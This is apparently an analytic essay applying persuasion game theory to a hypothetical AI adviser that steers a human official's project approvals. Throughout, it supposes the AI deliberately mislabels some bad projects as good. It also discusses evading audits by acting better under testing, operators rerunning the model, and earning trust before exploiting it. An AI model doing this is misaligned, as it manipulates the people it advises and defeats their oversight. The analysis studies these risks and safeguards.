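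A less cautious AI would weigh the possible priors by their probability. De Clippel and Zhang show how to do this for a sender who is unsure of the receiver's updating rule. The sender averages its payoff over the possible rules at each correct posterior, then concavifies the result. The method applies here too, since a different prior counts as a distortion function. If priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are equally likely, the AI still designs for 0.2. If it is 80% sure of 0.3 and gives the others 10% each, it does better to design for 0.3 and give up on persuading a human whose prior is 0.2, for an expected approval rate of 54%. So the AI's uncertainty about the prior makes it more honest only if that uncertainty is large enough.

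Small errors have a similar effect. De Clippel and Zhang consider a sender who expects the receiver's belief to fall within ε of the correct posterior and wants persuasion to work despite any such error. The sender therefore aims for a correct posterior equal to the receiver's threshold plus ε. With ε = 0.1, the AI has to bring the official's correct posterior to 0.6, so approvals fall from 60% to 50%, and the official is right 80% of the time.

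With more than two states, the receiver does not always gain when the sender is unsure of the receiver's prior. Kosterina finds that an unsure sender hedges by recommending the action in more states, but less often in each. Suppose projects can be good, mediocre or disastrous. An AI that knows the official's prior might pass off mediocre projects as good, but not disastrous ones. An AI that is unsure of the prior might pass off fewer mediocre projects but some disastrous ones. In Kosterina's courtroom example, a prosecutor who knows the judge's prior may never get a completely innocent defendant convicted, while one who does not know it sometimes will.

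The less the sender knows about the receiver's prior, the worse the sender always does. The receiver can also do worse as the sender knows less, but she always does better than she would with a sender that knows her prior exactly. As the sender gets closer to knowing nothing about her prior, its recommendations approach those she would choose with full information.

### Can a superhuman AI learn the receiver?

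An AI that talks to the official every day can watch what she approves and narrow down her prior. If priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are equally likely, learning which one is hers raises the AI's average approval rate from 47.5% to 61.4% and lowers the official's average accuracy from 82.5% to 68.6%. The two changes are the same size because every extra approval is of a bad project.

Two studies show AI systems learning to persuade, but in both the receivers are language models. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a language model, rewarding it for changing the beliefs of a second model whose parameters stayed fixed. A model with three billion parameters reached results comparable to those of much larger ones, and its skill carried over to receivers built on other models. Forty-five people took part, but only to judge from 149 transcripts whether the receiver's beliefs had changed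 in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated receivers more human. They split testimony from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into pieces of evidence and had language models play the court. They instructed each model to update its beliefs using a particular equation, such as Bayes' rule or Grether's rule. Large models could follow the equations, but small ones needed training, which cut their belief error by 26.5% for parameter values not used in training. Small persuaders trained against a mixture of these receivers then shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian receivers, even when the target was another company's model, GPT-5-mini.

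That result supports the idea that a persuader benefits from preparing for several kinds of mind. It doesn't show that an AI can work out which kind it faces, or that real people follow any of the equations. Cheng and colleagues reduced the error measured against the equation, and the people they recruited only checked the labels on the evidence. Cheng and colleagues also note that language models can differ from people by reasoning too rationally. Even if a persuader practises on a simulated official millions of times, how well it learns to persuade the real one depends on the simulation's accuracy.

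Even a persuader that knew exactly how the receiver thinks would still have to find the right message. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a persuader who has a set of true facts and wants to choose some of them so that the receiver's belief in a claim passes a threshold. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given selection works, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the search can grow exponentially with the number of facts. The problem is hard because each new fact can change what the others imply.

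Wojtowicz's proof has a gap because it assumes that when no element belongs to every set in a group, no two of the sets overlap. The theorem can be proved another way. Suppose each fact settles some of the official's worries about a project but rules out one way the project could be good. The AI must then settle every worry with as few facts as possible. This is the set cover problem, which is known to be hard.

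The theorem is about the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that some cases are easy. If every fact is an independent measurement, the persuader can report only the favourable ones. With 37 facts, about the number of claims the AI made per conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, there are about 137 billion possible selections, and a computer with a good model of the listener could search them all. A hundred facts allow about 10³⁰ selections, too many to search in full, but an AI needs only one that works and may find it by shortcuts. The theorem therefore only weakly limits a superhuman persuader. It may limit the official more, because checking that a selection is persuasive does not show that it is fair. To learn whether other facts from the same set would support the opposite conclusion, she would have to do the hard search herself.

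## Whether an AI can commit, and whether software commits better than people

The calculations so far have relied on the AI announcing a scheme and keeping to it. This assumption combines four conditions:

1. The AI fixes its rule before it sees the project.
2. The official knows the rule.
3. The AI still follows the rule once it has seen the project.
4. The AI has no other channel through which it could undo the rule.

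*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) divides the assumption a little differently. It notes that in the standard model, the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran, sees all the results, and can rely on them being genuine.

An adviser can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, an AI might always call 3/7 of bad projects good without telling the official that it does so. It follows a fixed rule, but the rule is no use to her because she cannot work out how likely a project is to be good when the AI calls it good.

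Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, show that an extra channel of communication can change how a committed party behaves. In their example, an organisation commits to a procedure for handling grievances, and outsiders punish it if they think it has mishandled one. If outsiders see only its decisions, it sometimes commits to remedying valid grievances, because this makes its dismissals more believable. If it can also release information about each case, it goes back to dismissing all grievances.

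### Cheap talk and partial commitment

In cheap talk, nothing makes the AI follow its rule, so the official ignores its advice and rejects every project. Kamenica and Lin (2025) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, for almost all payoffs, a sender gains from commitment exactly when a committed sender gains from randomising. The AI needs both commitment and randomisation, because it has to treat identical bad projects differently. If it could commit but not randomise, it would do best to tell the truth, and the official would always decide correctly. A ban on randomising would also have to cover advice based on irrelevant details, because an AI could use file numbers in place of coin tosses.

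Real commitment may lie somewhere in between. Suppose that the AI's scheme binds it with probability r, and that otherwise it says "good" whatever the project is like. The official knows r but cannot tell which case she is in. If the scheme calls a share x of bad projects good, she approves on hearing "good" only if

rx + (1 − r) ≤ 3/7

The AI makes up for its weaker commitment by announcing a more honest scheme. With r = 0.8, it announces that it will call 2/7 of bad projects good, and its unbound reports raise the total to 3/7. With r = 4/7, it has to announce complete honesty. Approvals stay at 60% until r falls below 4/7, then drop to zero, because even a completely honest scheme can no longer make up for the unbound reports.

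The official is right 70% of the time on both sides of the drop, so commitment helps the AI a great deal without helping her, as long as she knows how strong it is. If she thinks the scheme always binds when it binds only 80% of the time, she approves 68% of projects and is right 62% of the time. If she thinks it always binds when it never does, she approves everything and is right 30% of the time.

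Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) develop the general theory in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* and show that sudden collapses like this one can occur whenever sender and receiver are in conflict. Such collapses rarely occur at full commitment, so a slight doubt about the sender's word usually does the sender little harm.

They also show that weaker commitment can help the receiver. In their example, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and a small one in between. With a fully independent bank, the best report for the leader leaves the firm with an expected profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can interfere a third of the time, she has to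 commission a fully honest report to keep the firm's trust, and its expected profit rises to 1/3. If she can interfere more often than that, the report becomes useless and the expected profit falls back to 1/4.

The official gets no such benefit, because she already learns the whole truth from the AI's "bad" reports, and weaker commitment cannot make them more informative. If she could also fund a small pilot, she might be in the firm's position.

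### Binding the adviser or making it prove its claims

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) compares senders who can say anything with senders who can stay silent but cannot lie. If the AI can only prove a project's quality or say nothing, and cannot commit to a scheme, it proves the quality of every good project, and the official treats silence as bad news. If the AI can commit, it can promise to stay silent about good projects too, so that the official can no longer infer from silence that a project is bad.

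The table applies their model to the official, including their assumption that an unbound AI proves a project's quality whenever the project is good.

| Probability that the scheme binds | Approved, AI can say anything | Official is right | Approved, AI must prove or stay silent | Official is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 54% | 76% |
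| 100% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

An official who can demand proof should therefore prefer an adviser that cannot commit.

Fréchette and colleagues tested the model on 384 students, who each played 25 rounds as either sender or receiver. A ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The sender first chose a public rule for sending messages, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The receiver's message came from the public rule with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the group.

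In their 2019 draft, Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. As commitment rose from 20% to 100%, this correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.34 for senders who could lie and fell from 0.89 to 0.78 for senders who could not. The theory predicts the same directions but larger changes, with both groups ending at 0.50. The changes were smaller partly because some senders behaved as if the public rule did not bind them even when it did, which the researchers call commitment blindness.

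The draft also describes a simpler game with 70 players and full commitment. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the correct posterior for red was above one half, and 11% of the time when it was below. A Bayesian would have guessed red 100% and 0% of the time. Against these receivers, a sender did best by being slightly more honest than the theory recommends.

The results support the model's account of what commitment does, but the senders and receivers were all people. An AI trained to win approvals might find the profitable schemes that many of the students missed. The large gap between 0.34 and 0.78 at full commitment also suggests that a rule against false statements helps receivers more in practice than the theory implies.

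### The argument that software can commit

A human adviser who promises to follow a rule can break the promise on seeing the case. A program seems different, for five reasons:

- Its owner can publish the code, so that users know the rule.
- A computer runs the code as written, whatever the case looks like.
- Outsiders can copy it and run it themselves.
- They can test it on past cases before anyone relies on it.
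- The computer can log every input and output for later checks.

Boleslavsky and Shadmehr name algorithms, AI and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) as possible sources of commitment, alongside institutions, formal contracts and reputation. They mention this in one sentence and do not argue for it.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a more developed example of code as a credible promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program, because any change to the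 text makes the other program defect. Without such programs, players of a single round could not credibly promise to cooperate if the other did.

This equilibrium requires the programs' texts to match exactly, so a program with one extra space would be treated as hostile even if it behaved identically. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls such equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. Tennenholtz's result also assumes that each side can read the other's program and that this program is the one that runs. Both assumptions are in doubt with an AI adviser.

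### How far the argument applies to AI advisers

A short program could carry out the scheme in the worked example by taking a project's quality as input and drawing a random number, and anyone could read the code. But something has to tell the program whether the project is good. If the AI does this, it can label a bad project good before the program runs, so publishing the code doesn't commit the AI to the scheme.

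The alternative is to treat the whole AI as the program. The objections to this are inferences from how language models work and how companies usually run them, not from experiments on commitment.

**Publishing the code.** A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a rule. In one sense a model with fixed weights is perfectly committed, because it can only do what its weights and input produce. But the official needs to know how often it calls bad projects good, and she cannot work that out by reading the weights. She has to estimate it by running the model on projects whose quality she already knows. She would need about 300 bad projects to tell a model that passes 3/7 of them from one that passes half, and even then she would miss the difference one time in five (with a 5% risk of a false alarm). The difference matters because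 if she approves every project that the laxer model calls good, she is right only 65% of the time.

Most people use an AI through a company's servers and cannot easily confirm which model answered them. The company can also change the model's instructions, which changes the signalling scheme without changing the weights.

Outsiders can use a copy of the AI adviser to check it, but the operator can also run the model twice on each project and pass on only the better answer. Under the 3/7 scheme, a bad project would then get at least one "good" 67% of the time. An official who did not know about the second run would approve 77% of projects and make the right decision on 53% of all projects.

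A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so test results are weaker evidence that it follows its reporting rule. Logs record what the model reported, but if the rule is to call bad projects "good" 3/7 of the time, a single "good" for a bad project doesn't break it.

These objections have partial answers. In *attestation*, a chip signs a statement that identifies the software it has loaded, and users can compare this with the published version. If the statement covers the instructions as well as the weights, users can detect secret substitutions, though it does not show what scheme the software follows. Auditors can estimate the scheme from a large enough set of known cases. If the model also took its random numbers from a public source, auditors could check each message separately once they knew the project's quality.

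Reputation can help too. Arieli and Stewart cite work by James Best and Daniel Quigley, and by Laurent Mathevet, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, which shows that a sender in a cheap-talk game who wants to keep a good reputation can sometimes do about as well as one with full commitment. An AI that advises millions of people quickly builds a long record, but that record is weaker evidence about the next model the company installs.

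People also commit through institutions. A government can give its central bank independence, and a company can sign a contract. According to work that Boleslavsky and Shadmehr cite, even autocrats can bind themselves by choosing who staffs an institution. These arrangements are imperfect, so Lipnowski and colleagues model them with a probability of interference.

Software clearly commits better than people when the rule is short, the input comes from someone else, and users can verify what ran. A large language model run by a company has no such general advantage. It is more consistent than a person, but its commitment depends on the company not changing it, and therefore on the same contracts, regulators and reputations that bind human advisers. In the formula above, r would then mostly measure how far the official can trust the company.

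### Substitutes for commitment

If the AI cannot prove that it follows a rule, the official might learn the rule from experience. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) study a receiver who sees the true state after each round and counts how often each message went with each state. They prove that the sender loses little when the receiver has to learn the rule this way, provided that there are few messages and each one leaves her well away from the point where she would change her decision.

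The AI's preferred scheme does the opposite, because a "good" report leaves the official exactly 50% sure that the project is good. Suppose she has seen 40 "good" reports and approves the next project reported as good if at least half of the 40 were right. Under the 3/7 scheme, she approves such a project only 56% of the time, and approvals fall to about 34% of all projects. If the AI called only a quarter of bad projects good, at least half of the 40 reports would almost always be right, and she would approve about 46% of all projects. The AI can therefore have reason to give better advice to an official who has to learn the scheme than to one who knows it.

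This works only if she finds out how good the rejected projects were, which real officials often cannot do. Probine and colleagues still assume that the sender sticks to one scheme throughout. An AI that is not bound to a scheme could be honest for a hundred projects and then exploit the trust it had earned.

Verifiable evidence can replace commitment more completely. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender privately runs experiments and shows the receiver whichever results it likes, but it cannot fake any. The receiver does not know how many experiments the sender ran. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can still do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response that the sender never prefers to the ones it is aiming for. For the AI, rejection is such a response.

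Suppose the AI is equally likely to be able to test a project once or twice, and the official cannot tell which. She allows for hidden failures, so the AI has to use a stricter test, which a bad project passes 32% of the time. Because some projects can be tested twice, 3/7 of bad projects end up with at least one pass. Approvals return to 60% and the official is right 70% of the time, as under full commitment. If the AI had no test to run for one project in ten, some good projects would come without evidence, and approvals could not exceed 54%.

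Payments can also make advice credible. In Geffner (2026), *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, the sender can say anything but signs a binding contract to make payments that depend on the receiver's action and the state, which is revealed later. For example, a shopkeeper might promise to refund defective products. Geffner proves that a sender who commits to a lottery over such contracts, and privately sees which one is drawn, can earn exactly as much as in Bayesian persuasion, even if no one receives the payments.

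In the official's case, the lottery could determine whether the AI's operator must pay a fine whenever the official approves a bad project. The fine would exceed the value of an approval and apply with probability 4/7. The AI knows whether it applies and calls a bad project good only when it doesn't, which reproduces the 3/7 scheme. If the fine always applied, the AI would do best to always tell the truth, and the official would always be right. She should therefore insist on writing the contract herself. The method works only if someone establishes each approved project's quality afterwards and the AI's choices respond to its operator's losses.

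*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without prior commitment by having the persuader describe its own honesty during the conversation. A car seller might tell a buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller will lie about it. The buyer can then update on the seller's claim as if she knew the scheme. When GPT-5 used a version with explicit calculations, other language models accepted its proposals 98% of the time on average, compared with 63% for a simple baseline.

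He and colleagues measured how often listeners accepted, but not whether they were right to, and the method doesn't ensure that the stated odds are true. An AI could tell the official that it calls 3/7 of bad projects good and then call every bad project good.
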